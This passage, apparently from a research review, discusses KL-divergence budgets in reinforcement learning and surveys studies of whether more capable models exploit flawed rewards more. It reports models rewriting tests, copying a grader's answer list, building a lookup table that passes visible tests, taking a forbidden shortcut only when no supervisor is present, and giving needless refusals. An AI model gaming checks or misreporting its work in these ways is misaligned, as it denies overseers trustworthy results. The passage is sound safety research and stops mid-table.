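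With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5. Empty exchanges use few tokens, so many fit into one conversation, and the teacher switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. With 10 nats, the teacher could not guarantee silence, but it used nearly all of the budget to move towards it and partly succeeded.

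Most of the divergence came from the first few replies. After several silent turns, the reference model predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. The policy in the proof also diverges a lot once, when it switches, and very little afterwards.

GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the less optimized teacher:

| Comparison | Better teacher | More complex or unpredictable teacher |
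|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10-nat teacher | base model, 84.7% | base model, 71.0% |
| Base model and 20-nat teacher | base model, 88.7% | base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat and 20-nat teachers | 10-nat teacher, 82.3% | 10-nat teacher, 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues also argue that the 10-nat teacher had moved further from people than from the model. A response pattern that becomes certain at a divergence of 10 nats has a probability of about one in 22,000 under the reference model. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 human conversations behind the training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." They did not measure how often such conversations occur.

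### Total and per-token divergence

Developers often track the average divergence per token. By that measure, a longer conversation with the same total budget should stay closer to normal, because the budget is spread over more tokens. Cohen and colleagues tested this by training the teachers further on 512-token conversations while keeping the total budgets at 10 and 20 nats.

The longer conversations were no closer to normal, as the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20. A budget of 20 nats over 512 tokens and one of 10 nats over 256 both average 0.039 nats per token, but the larger total allows a more complete switch to silence, and a longer conversation has more turns after the switch. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think in terms of total divergence.

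A fixed per-token budget allows a larger total when a stronger model writes longer answers. If a developer keeps the average at 0.001 nats per token while answers grow from 1,000 to 20,000 tokens, the total rises from 1 nat to 20, which equals the larger budget in this experiment. The same per-token setting then allows a switch that it previously ruled out.

### What the experiment leaves untested

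The experiment supports the claim that an optimizer can push an imitator into simple, inhuman behaviour using a small number of nats. It doesn't confirm the theorem's claim that nearly reward-maximizing policies are simple because they maximize a simple goal. Silence was simple and probably earned the most reward available, but that was an accident of how the classifier scored an empty reply. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this. With a different scorer, the best strategy might have been complicated and used much more of the budget.

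Cohen and colleagues also used a single base model and varied only the budget and the length of the conversation. Testing the fourth premise would require several imitators of different quality, each with the same reward, optimizer and total budget.

Another possible explanation for silence using so little of the budget is that base models tend to continue whatever pattern is in front of them, and a few empty turns make a strong pattern. A better imitator might give a teacher's silence a lower probability at the start, or treat it as unusual and predict that the teacher will soon speak, and either would make silence use more of the budget. But a better imitator might also pick up the pattern sooner, which would make silence use less.

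The results describe what happens when optimization succeeds. Cohen and colleagues ran the 10-nat experiment four times and discarded one run because its teacher earned much less reward than the others. Discarding it is reasonable in a study of well-optimized agents, but that run means the same budget didn't reliably lead to the same exploitation.

The theory may not apply to real networks, because they are not Solomonoff inductors. Cohen and colleagues cite an argument by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that neural networks generalize well because they approximate Solomonoff induction's preference for short programs. Even if he is right, a network could give much less weight to switching programs than the ideal imitator does. The theorem's guarantee depends on the imitator considering every program, including strange ones that behave normally until some arbitrary event.

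### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) introduces an imitator that takes the lowest of several estimates instead of averaging them, as a Bayesian imitator would. Cohen and colleagues propose using this imitator as the reference policy.

This pessimistic imitator ranks its models of the people by their current weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number that the developer chooses. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person to act instead.

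Suppose a coding assistant is used with a new programming language and has two models of its programmers. The honest model, with 99% of the weight, predicts that they will write a genuine solution. The tampering model, with 1%, predicts that they will rewrite the tests. A Bayesian imitator gives rewriting the tests a probability of 1%, so an optimizer can make it certain using 4.61 nats of its budget. With α set to 0.001, the pessimistic imitator keeps both models and gives rewriting the tests a probability of zero because the honest model gives it zero, so no finite budget allows it.

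The tampering model also gives the genuine solution a probability of zero, so the assistant has to ask for help. Once a programmer writes a genuine solution, the tampering model loses all its weight, and the assistant can act alone the next time.

The guarantee holds because the pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it. As long as the true model of the people is among them, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people do, so the overrating term in the formula for KL(π ‖ τ) can't be positive. Any policy within b nats of the imitator is therefore also within b nats of the people, including policies that only a very strong optimizer would find.

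The true model stays among the models kept with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. If w is one in 1,000 and α is one in 100,000, that probability is at least 99%.

A better imitator can make the budget as safe as one measured from the people themselves, but no safer. Under a KL cap, something the people rarely do can still become common. The guarantee is strongest for things they never do.

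### What the guarantee costs

The main drawback is inaction. If the lowest probabilities add up to 0.5, any policy that always acts without help has a divergence of at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and if they add up to zero, the divergence is infinite. The optimizer must therefore be able to decline to act, ideally by passing the decision to a person.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that requests for help become rarer over time. If one cubes the probability of asking at each step and adds up the results over an infinite lifetime, the expected total is at most

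A · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12),

where A is the number of possible actions. With two actions and the values of α and w above, this is about 5 × 10¹⁹, so the formula gives no useful limit over any realistic lifetime.

A toy example did much better than this worst case. An imitator learned to choose restaurant features for three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million possible models of the human agent. A client would quit if the choices became clearly inconsistent with their tastes. Across 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator averaged about 487 requests for help per run, and no client quit. Three eighths of the steps involved a recommendation, and the imitator asked for help on about 4% of those.

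The guarantee also holds only if the true model of the people is among the models considered, which is unrealistic for actual people. Setting α requires an estimate of that model's starting weight, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda have no general way to make one. No one knows how to approximate the method well for large language models, either. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a step in that direction, but they hesitate to endorse this where catastrophes are possible unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant possibilities. Staying close to how people act may also limit how far a system can surpass them.

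More data makes this imitator's models agree, which raises their lowest estimates towards the people's true probabilities. The same budget then allows more useful policies, and the imitator asks for help less often. The safety guarantee stays the same, so a better pessimistic imitator doesn't justify a larger budget.

### Related methods

Other research on asking for help guarantees how well an agent performs as it learns, whereas a KL budget needs a reference policy that never overestimates how likely the trusted people are to take an action. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) studies agents that should eventually avoid catastrophe nearly as well as a mentor while asking less and less often. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) give an algorithm for environments where some mistakes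 are permanent. Its total shortfall in reward and its number of requests both grow more slowly than time, provided that the agent can transfer knowledge between similar situations.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a similar method that works with existing models. It draws a response from one of k models chosen at random, then checks how probable the response is under each model. It accepts the response with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. If it rejects R responses in a row, it gives no answer. The probability of an unsafe output is at most R times the average probability of an unsafe output across the s safest models, even if nobody knows which those are.

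With three models, two of them safe, the chance of no answer depends on how much the safe models overlap. To calculate the overlap, take the lower of the two safe models' probabilities for each response and add these up over all responses. If the overlap is at least 0.2, the chance of no answer is at most 0.9ᴿ. The smallest R that brings this bound below 1% is 44, which also allows up to 44 times the safe models' average risk.

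Even harmless language models may overlap very little on long responses, because small differences accumulate. Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap can shrink exponentially with length. The method therefore suits yes-or-no answers and chemical formulas better than the long programs a coding assistant writes.

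## Whether more capable agents exploit faulty rewards more

A KL cap allows every optimizer the same distance from the reference policy, but a weak optimizer may never find the worst policies within that distance. A developer could therefore keep a budget that has never caused trouble, switch to a stronger model, and see exploits that the budget had always permitted. The opposing argument depends on this happening in practice, and the experimental evidence for it is mixed.

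### The argument from stronger search

Under a cap of 5 nats, ideal training can raise the rate of an exploit from one in ten thousand to the 62% calculated earlier, while training that never samples the exploit leaves its rate about where it started. Both outcomes are within the cap, and the difference comes entirely from how well training searches for the exploit.

A few training runs without exploitation are therefore weak evidence that a budget is safe. If each run has a 3% chance of discovering the exploit, there is a 74% chance that ten runs will all miss it. After ten runs without exploitation, a developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance of discovery is below 26% per run, and only for the model and optimizer used in those runs. If a stronger model raises the chance to 90%, the same budget will probably fail on the first run.

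The argument is weaker against a calculated budget, because the ceilings for quantilizers and KL caps hold even under perfect search. A developer who found those ceilings acceptable can improve the optimizer without exceeding them, as long as the reference policy stays the same.

A new base model changes the reference policy, though, and some of the search happens inside that policy, since an agent can look around its workspace and try out ideas before it answers. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a run, outside training, in which OpenAI's o3 model came across the grader's list of answers and copied it in two steps, where honest work takes about eight. If the reference policy explores in the same way, such an exploit uses none of the budget and counts towards the base exploit rate. Developers can strengthen the training algorithm's search with any base model, for example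 by drawing more samples per problem, which makes fuller use of the available nats.

### Larger networks in simulated environments

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test of whether more capable agents exploit faulty rewards more, in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They defined optimization power as the range of policies an agent can effectively search, and varied it by changing the size of the neural network, the number of training steps, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations. The agents controlled traffic, set restrictions during a COVID outbreak, gave insulin to a simulated diabetic or played the Atari game Riverraid. Across these four environments, the researchers wrote nine proxy rewards that each differed from the true reward in a plausible way.

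In the main experiments, the largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those five it fell suddenly at a particular size.

One traffic agent controlled cars joining a motorway. Its true objective was a short average commute, but its proxy reward was a high average speed. Smaller networks merged the cars, slightly slowing the traffic already on the motorway. Networks above a certain size stopped the joining cars on the ramp instead. This raised the average speed, because cars on the motorway greatly outnumbered the stopped ones, but it lengthened the average commute, because the stopped cars stayed on the ramp.

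A developer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning. Checking that the proxy and true rewards usually agree would not have helped much either, because Pan and colleagues found that the two were positively correlated in most cases, including cases where training on the proxy lowered the true reward.

The other three ways of increasing optimization power supported the stronger-search argument less clearly. With more training steps in the Atari game, the true reward first rose and then fell. More precise actions in traffic and more testing for infections in the COVID simulation both lowered the true reward, but neither clearly raised the proxy reward. Those two results fit the argument poorly, since a better search should find policies with higher proxy reward.

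Some proxy rewards caused no problems at any network size. When the Atari agent was rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks generally flew better and also earned more points, the true reward. The insulin result is also less serious than it sounds. Larger networks lowered the patient's health risk, and the true reward fell only because it included the cost of treatment.

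Pan and colleagues trained these agents by reinforcement learning on the proxy reward and describe no pretrained policy that the agents had to stay close to. Their study therefore varies search under an effectively unlimited budget, but doesn't vary the base model. A larger network can also represent policies that a smaller one cannot, so size changed both which policies were available and how well training searched them.

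Pan and colleagues' detection experiment does bear on conservatism budgets. They tried to detect harmful policies by measuring each policy's distance from a trusted one, using two measures related to KL divergence. Random guessing would rank a harmful policy as further away than an acceptable one 50% of the time. Their detector based on average Jensen–Shannon divergence did so 89% of the time in one traffic task but only 45% in the COVID task. Every detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one task. In these environments, harmful policies were not reliably further from the trusted policy than acceptable ones.

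### Language models of several sizes with the same flawed reward

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* found a similar threshold in language models. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on programming problems, using an incomplete test suite with three known weaknesses as the reward. A response counted as a hack if it scored at least 80% on this suite and below 10% on a complete suite kept for measurement. With the same amount of training at each size, the hacking rate rose from the 8% already reported at 1.5B to 48% at 7B and 65% at 14B.

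They also measured how well the models understood the exploits. They showed each model a fixed set of programs that passed the incomplete suite but failed the complete one, then asked whether the program solved the problem, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and why. The 1.5B model gave clear answers to all three questions for 10% of the programs, the 7B model for 62% and the 14B model for 78%.

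During training, the 14B model began to explain exploits at around step 103, well before sustained hacking began at around step 164. The pass rate on the complete suite peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. A developer who stopped at step 100 would have seen a successful run, and might have credited the reward or the budget for a result that depended on stopping early.

These results support the claim that larger models are better at finding exploits. They don't show that larger models exploit more per nat of KL divergence, because the comparison holds the amount of training fixed rather than the divergence. The larger models may simply have moved further from their starting policies.

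*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) comes closer to testing a fixed budget. Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5B, 3B, 7B and 14B parameters, using a KL coefficient of 0.01 for all four. The models were already instruction-tuned, so the reference was not a raw base model. In training, they moved through small text-based grids and earned a visible reward, while a hidden reward measured what the designers wanted. Before this training, all four sizes scored near the minimum and showed no gap like the one that appeared later.

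In one grid, a shortcut leads through a forbidden square. The visible reward penalizes the shortcut only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden reward always penalizes it. Two of three runs with the 7B model reached a visible reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10. The 14B model reached a visible reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. The gap between the two rewards is about 15 for both sizes in these rounded figures, although Çağatan and Zhao describe it as narrower at 14B.

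With the same coefficient, the larger model ended up with a higher true reward and about the same proxy gap. The gap arises only when the supervisor is absent, so equal gaps suggest that both models took the unsupervised shortcut about equally often. The larger model's better scores must then have come from something else, such as finding the goal more reliably or avoiding the penalty when supervised.

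The result was less encouraging on a second grid, where agents were supposed to complete laps of a track but could earn visible reward by stepping back and forth over one square. Both the 7B and the 14B model learned to do this, earning a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. Completing laps would have earned a hidden reward of about 50. The experiments used few runs per model, and the 14B runs on these two grids ended before training had fully converged.

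Larger models do not always exploit faulty rewards more, even when the reward design is fixed. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models hacked less, though the 32B model still hacked 11.9% of the time in the best case.

### Exploit rates of released models

Thaman's benchmark gives models multi-step tasks such as cleaning data, investigating server logs and speeding up code. Each task can be done honestly, but the workspace also contains realistic ways to cheat. Automated checks search the log of each run for signs of exploitation, such as skipped steps or changes to the code that measures performance.

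The two DeepSeek exploit rates mentioned earlier come from this benchmark. Both models share the same 671-billion-parameter base model. DeepSeek-V3 (0.6%) relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning in post-training, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero (13.9%) went through reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The 95% confidence intervals (0.1–2.6% and 10.0–18.5%) don't overlap, and R1-Zero had the higher rate in all four task families.

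Pretraining cannot explain the difference, because V3 and R1-Zero share it. Thaman notes that the models differ in their whole post-training, not only in the use of reinforcement learning. The benchmark doesn't include the base model. If the base model's exploit rate is about the same as V3's, reaching R1-Zero's rate requires a KL divergence of only 0.31 nats, so even a tight KL budget might not have prevented the increase.

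Across all thirteen models tested, the correlation between task completion and exploitation rates is about 0.26, which is too weak to distinguish from chance in so small a group. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks and exploited none, while o3 completed 87.9% and exploited 11.8%.

On SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps between their pass rates on visible and hidden tests, though even the strongest still had a gap. Zhao and colleagues used scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, as a rough measure of capability. Nearly all the models passed almost every visible test, but the stronger ones passed many more of the hidden tests.

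Most of this gap does not come from deliberate exploits. Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs by hand and found that features that worked separately but not together were a more common problem. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones because its parts did not share the information needed for a combined query. The trend therefore mainly shows that stronger models write better software.

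Longer search had a different effect from a stronger model. When Zhao and colleagues let the agents keep revising their programs, the extra steps did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse.

The search that produced the lookup-table compiler shows how this can happen. Earlier in that search, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure selected the lookup table instead because it passed 97% of the visible tests, although it passed none of the hidden ones.

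An earlier experiment by the same group showed a stronger version of this effect. Agents rewrote small programs for graphics chips. The visible score was each program's speed in isolation, and the real goal was the speed of a full training job. The share of tasks with a visible improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points at step 10 and by 57.8 points at step 100. This gap probably overstates cheating, since an honest improvement to one program may not speed up the whole job.

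*EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark of cheating on programming problems, found that the trend depends on the developer. Anthropic's more capable reasoning models exploited less, but OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 had higher exploit rates on ambiguous problems, of which there were only nine.

### Why the results point in different directions

| Study | What varies | What it measures | Result as capability rises |
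|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | network size | fall in true reward | worse for five of nine proxies |
| *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* | model size, same training | programs that pass only the flawed tests | more exploitation |
| Çağatan and Zhao | model size, same KL coefficient | visible minus hidden reward | gap remains at every size |
| Thaman | released model | signs of exploitation in logs | no clear trend |
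| Zhao and colleagues | released model | visible minus hidden pass rate | smaller gap |

The results disagree partly because the benchmarks measure different things. An honest attempt that fails on combined features adds to the gap on SpecBench but doesn't count as an exploit on Thaman's benchmark. An agent that reads the grader's private files does commit an exploit on Thaman's benchmark, even if its answer is correct.

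Comparisons between released models can also mislead because the models differ in training as well as capability. Thaman found that, within each of four companies' ranges, models whose post-training relies more heavily on reinforcement learning have higher exploitation rates. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rises from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3. Among Anthropic's, it is 3.9% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across these pairs, exploitation rises with release date for OpenAI and falls for Anthropic, but neither trend shows the effect of a stronger base model.

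Even with perfect measurements, greater capability could increase or decrease exploitation, because an agent that can exploit a reward may not be inclined to or need to.

Larger models recognize flaws more often, as the tests of understanding in the Qwen2.5 models showed. Training on a flawed reward also increases this recognition. At step 40 of training, the 14B model's reasoning described a fixed set of example hacks as correct solutions 82% of the time. By step 200, it described them as wrong 74% of the time.

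Models that can explain an exploit don't always use it. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B could explain exploits in 82% of the programs, more than any other model in the cross-family comparison, yet it hacked less often than the other instruction-tuned models. The researchers suggest that its safety training partly suppressed the behaviour.

**Wanting** here means only that the model is ready to use a flaw it recognizes, whether or not it intends to cheat. Among exploits where Thaman could read the model's reasoning, 72% came with an explicit justification, often that the shortcut was more efficient.

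Suppose a model recognizes a flaw in 20% of its attempts and exploits it in 5% of those, for an exploit rate of 1%. A stronger model recognizes a flaw in 60% of its attempts but, after better post-training, exploits it in only 1% of those, so its exploit rate is lower, at 0.6%.

If that post-trained model becomes the reference for further training, its restraint gives only modest protection under a KL cap. In an attempt where the model recognizes a flaw, making exploitation certain takes 3.0 nats of KL divergence for the weaker model and 4.6 for the stronger one.

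In an experiment on the 14B model, suppressed exploitation returned quickly. After hacking had become common, the researchers switched the reward to the complete test suite. The hacking rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, but the model could still explain the exploits about as well as before. When the researchers restored the flawed tests 60 steps later, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

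An agent that can do the task honestly has less to gain from an exploit. Thaman tested this by making the honest work harder while leaving the opportunities for exploitation unchanged. The harder versions had more data, tighter limits and extra hidden checks, and a typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. All thirteen models exploited more on the harder versions. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 0.0% to 1.2%, and o3 from 11.8% to 19.6%. The pattern across models is reliable, although the increases for individual models with rates near zero are too small to be reliable on their own.

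Other experiments had similar results. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on three puzzle games at five levels of difficulty and found that, for most combinations of model and game, hacking became more common as difficulty increased. On SpecBench, the gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program.

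Agents may look for exploits that don't exist. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) gave recent models twenty difficult problems from large software projects, after removing every copy of the solution from the environment. Nearly every model still searched for the answer, usually after an honest attempt had stalled, and some searched well beyond the project. These searches were concentrated on the hardest problems.

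Gui argues that this is a shortcut the models learned in training environments that leaked their answers, not a sign of intelligence. The DeepSeek comparison makes that plausible, but Gui tested only finished models, so he cannot separate what they learned in reinforcement learning from what they already had before it.

A stronger model should need exploits less if developers keep the tasks the same. If they move it to tasks at the edge of its ability, much of that need returns, and the model still has its greater knowledge of exploits. *EvilGenie* likewise raises the possibility that its own downward trend means only that exploitation has moved to harder tasks.

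Competence also helps only when a legitimate solution can score as high as the exploit. In the compiler search, the agent had already written a genuine compiler, but the lookup table scored higher.

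## Experiments that change the policy's size and hold the reward model fixed

Released models differ in too many ways to show whether a stronger base model makes a fixed budget safer or riskier. A cleaner test is to train policies of several sizes against one flawed reward, then check the results with a better measure of quality. Several studies have done this or come close, but only the oldest keeps the reward model fixed and reliably compares policies at the same KL divergence.

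### Two policies and one reward model

In 2022, Gao and colleagues needed more measurements than they could afford to collect from human raters, so they used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the true reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 90,000 pairs of responses labeled by the gold model. Then they optimized GPT-3 policies against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

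In one example, a 1.2B policy answered a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. "A sponge" had the highest proxy score among 10 answers, but an answer about a tornado had the highest among 1,000. The proxy score of the top answer rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while its gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

Single questions are erratic, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. The gain in true reward is then

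R(d) = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d(a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues attribute the term with b mostly to responses unlike those the proxy learned from, on which its scores become unreliable. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b. The best-of-n formula, chosen from data up to about 6 nats, correctly predicted results up to about 10. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the reference policy, where its slope is infinite.

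These formulas also show how much gain is lost when the cap is badly chosen. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and the reinforcement learning curve at d = exp(a/b − 1). At twice the best number of nats, a policy keeps 83% of its peak gain with best-of-n and 92% with reinforcement learning. At four times the best number, it keeps none with best-of-n and 61% with reinforcement learning. If the curves keep this shape, a cap carried over from an older base model greatly reduces the gain only when the best distance has changed by a large factor.

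To see whether policy size changes that distance, Gao and colleagues trained 1.2B and 6B policies against the same 12M-parameter proxy. They used no KL penalty and measured the KL divergence during training. The 6B policy started with a higher true reward and gained less. Its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, and the gap between proxy and true reward was also almost the same. A 3B proxy gave similar results.

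This result doesn't fit either argument about stronger base models. If the larger policy needed less optimization, its true reward should have peaked after fewer nats, and if it were better at finding flaws, its proxy gap should have been wider at the same divergence. A cap that suited the 1.2B policy would have suited the 6B policy about equally well. However, the larger policy gained less true reward with the same gap, so errors made up more of the rise in its proxy score. This would be expected under the normal model described earlier when responses vary less in quality.

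Gao and colleagues found the result counterintuitive. They tentatively explain it by treating training as an update to the starting policy. A larger policy starts out better because it imitates the human demonstrations better, but the reward model reweights its responses in the same way at either size.

Another of their experiments fits the opposing argument better. With policy size held at 1.2B, adding a KL penalty let training reach a higher proxy score at the same divergence but did not measurably improve true reward. Using the same divergence more efficiently only widened the gap between proxy score and true reward. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

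They also warn against extrapolating from the comparison of policy sizes. It covers only two sizes, and their models weren't powerful enough to manipulate a reward on purpose. They think the fitted curves may break down for models that can. The gold model was also no larger than the 6B policy, and any response that fooled both reward models would have counted as a real improvement.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) nonetheless cites the result to support using a single policy with 410 million parameters.

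Larger policies have also gained less in tests with much bigger models. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained policies with 9B to 200B parameters against a fixed 32B reward model. The average improvement on maths, programming and science questions fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest. The researchers did not measure exploits. The larger policies may have had less room to improve, or more of their training may have gone into exploiting the reward model's errors.

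### Story-writing policies and two kinds of judge

Generative reward models are language models that compare two responses and write a verdict. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used them in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* to train Qwen3 policies with 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B and 8B parameters to write short stories. A policy wrote two stories for each prompt, a 4B reward model picked one, and training made the winner more likely relative to the loser. The coefficient β, which sets the strength of the pull towards the reference policy, was 0.02 at every size.

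Raychev and colleagues compared snapshots of the policies using a separate 32B gold judge, trained on Reddit votes for human-written stories. They converted the judge's preferences into Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

The 4B judge came in two versions, one that reasoned before giving its verdict and one that answered directly. The reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge more often on human-written stories, so a developer choosing between them on a fixed test set would have picked it.

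With the reasoning judge, the 0.6B and 1.7B policies reached their best gold rating near the end of about 460 training steps. The 4B policy peaked around step 320 and the 8B policy around step 130. The 8B policy had the highest peak, but a training length that suited the small policies was far too long for it. Between steps 320 and 460, the 4B policy's rating from the judge that trained it rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

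With the direct judge, gold ratings rose with each increase in policy size, and the 8B policy was still near its best rating at step 450. The choice of judge mattered more for larger policies. The two judges led to similar peaks at 0.6B, but at 8B the policy trained with the direct judge peaked about 300 points higher.

Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but add that they can't identify the mechanism from the ratings. The early peak is also compatible with the optimistic argument's first premise, since the 8B policy may have needed fewer nats to write good stories and then kept training on the rest of the budget.

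The KL divergence at each peak would help separate these explanations, but the surviving records are unreliable. Some values were smoothed later, and some are negative, which a true KL divergence cannot be. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the larger policy had moved less after the same number of steps. If that was also true here, the 8B policy peaked at a lower KL divergence as well as after fewer steps, and a cap chosen for the 4B policy would have been too loose for the 8B policy.

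The direct judge's success with larger policies is weaker evidence than it looks. The gold judge also answers directly and comes from the same model family, so it may share the direct judge's preferences. With a 4B policy and a 4B judge, 94% of the stories from the best-rated snapshot under the direct judge opened with the same line. When a different, much larger Qwen model compared the best stories from the two kinds of training, it preferred those from the direct judge in only 42 of 80 cases. Each policy's curve also comes from a single training run.

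The budget may have been too tight to cause problems under the direct judge. In separate runs with that kind of judge, loosening β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122. At β = 0.02, the policy was probably still in the range where extra nats raise the gold rating.

### Wrongly credited criteria at three sizes

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured exploitation more directly. Each medical question came with a rubric, a weighted list of things a good answer should contain. A weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, judged which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. To check the verifier, they had a panel of three stronger models from different companies judge the same answers against the same criteria. They trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7B, 14B and 32B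 parameters as the policies, using a KL coefficient of 0.01.

Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria that the verifier credited at one checkpoint but not 25 steps earlier. Their exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members rejected. At every policy size, it began near 39% and climbed by about 25 percentage points. The verifier's typical errors included giving credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement or only implied a claim.

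All three policies ended with similar rewards from the weak verifier, but the larger ones earned higher rewards from the panel, so their final proxy gap was smaller. Credits gained during training were wrong about as often at every policy size. The larger policies still had a smaller gap because it covers every criterion, including those a policy already met before training, and a stronger model starts with more genuine credits.

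A better verifier made much more difference than a larger policy. When the 7B policy was trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier instead of GPT-4o-mini, the exploitation rate stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend.

Panel reward did not consistently peak sooner for larger policies. It was highest at step 250 for the 7B policy, step 200 for the 14B and step 400 for the 32B, the last step of its run. A developer could not have predicted these stopping points from size alone.

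Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for deciding when to stop training without using the panel. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and the developer then measures the probability the policy assigns to those answers without the rubric. Stopping when this measure was best lost at most 0.13% of the peak panel reward at any policy size, while stopping when the weak verifier's reward was highest lost between 0.45% and 1.81%.

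Panel reward is an imperfect measure of quality because the panel applies the same rubric. In the 7B run with the strong verifier, rubric-based judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. The trained answers were more complete, but longer and less accurate. The larger policies' lead on the panel may therefore overstate how much better their answers were. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each setting only once.

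### Refusals, length and other crude shortcuts

Larger policies did even better when the shortcut was crude. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, policies with 2B to 32B parameters answered questions about images and had to refuse dangerous questions. The simplest reward depended on whether a response refused, not on its quality, and was higher for a correct refusal than for a correct answer. The KL coefficient was 0.04 at all sizes.

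A large language model classified 42.6% of the 2B policy's responses after training as reward hacking, mostly needless or formulaic refusals. The share fell to 33.2% at 4B, 19.1% at 8B and 18.3% at 32B. These figures count all bad responses after training, including any that come from a habit of refusing the policies already had. The 32B policy still did worse after training than before on 54.9% of the test questions.

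A more extreme reward gave a very high score to one exact refusal sentence. The effect of size then depended on the training algorithm. The hacking rate dropped from 67.2% at 2B to 45.5% at 8B with DAPO, but stayed at 67–68% with RLOO.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters to summarize Reddit posts. Their methods learn directly from pairs of better and worse summaries, without a separate reward model. They tried seven values of the KL coefficient at each size and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries.

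With the same coefficients, the 1B model moved much further from its reference than the larger models and began to deteriorate almost immediately. The 6.9B model was less prone to this. The same coefficient therefore led to different distances at different model sizes.

Rafailov and colleagues also tested how well a summary's length alone predicted the increase in its probability during training. Length explained much more of the change in the 1B model than in the two larger models. Tighter budgets increased the reliance on length at every size. The researchers suggest that a model with little capacity or a tight budget relies on the simplest feature that separates good examples from bad ones. A smaller budget can therefore change which shortcut a model learns, as well as how much the model exploits it.

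This experiment cannot isolate the policy's size, because each policy also acts as its own reward model. A larger policy may exploit its reward less simply because it has learned a better one. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) has a similar limitation, because it pairs each policy with a proxy reward model of the same size and switches to a different gold model for the larger policies.

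### Equal nats, equal coefficients and equal steps

The studies disagree partly because they hold different things fixed.

| Study | Policy sizes | Held fixed besides the reward | Result as policies grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 1.2B and 6B | nats (compared at equal divergence) | smaller gain, same gap, same best distance |
| Hou and colleagues | 9B to 200B | training method | smaller gain, exploits not measured |
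| Raychev and colleagues, reasoning judge | 0.6B to 8B | coefficient and steps | 4B and 8B peak earlier, then decline |
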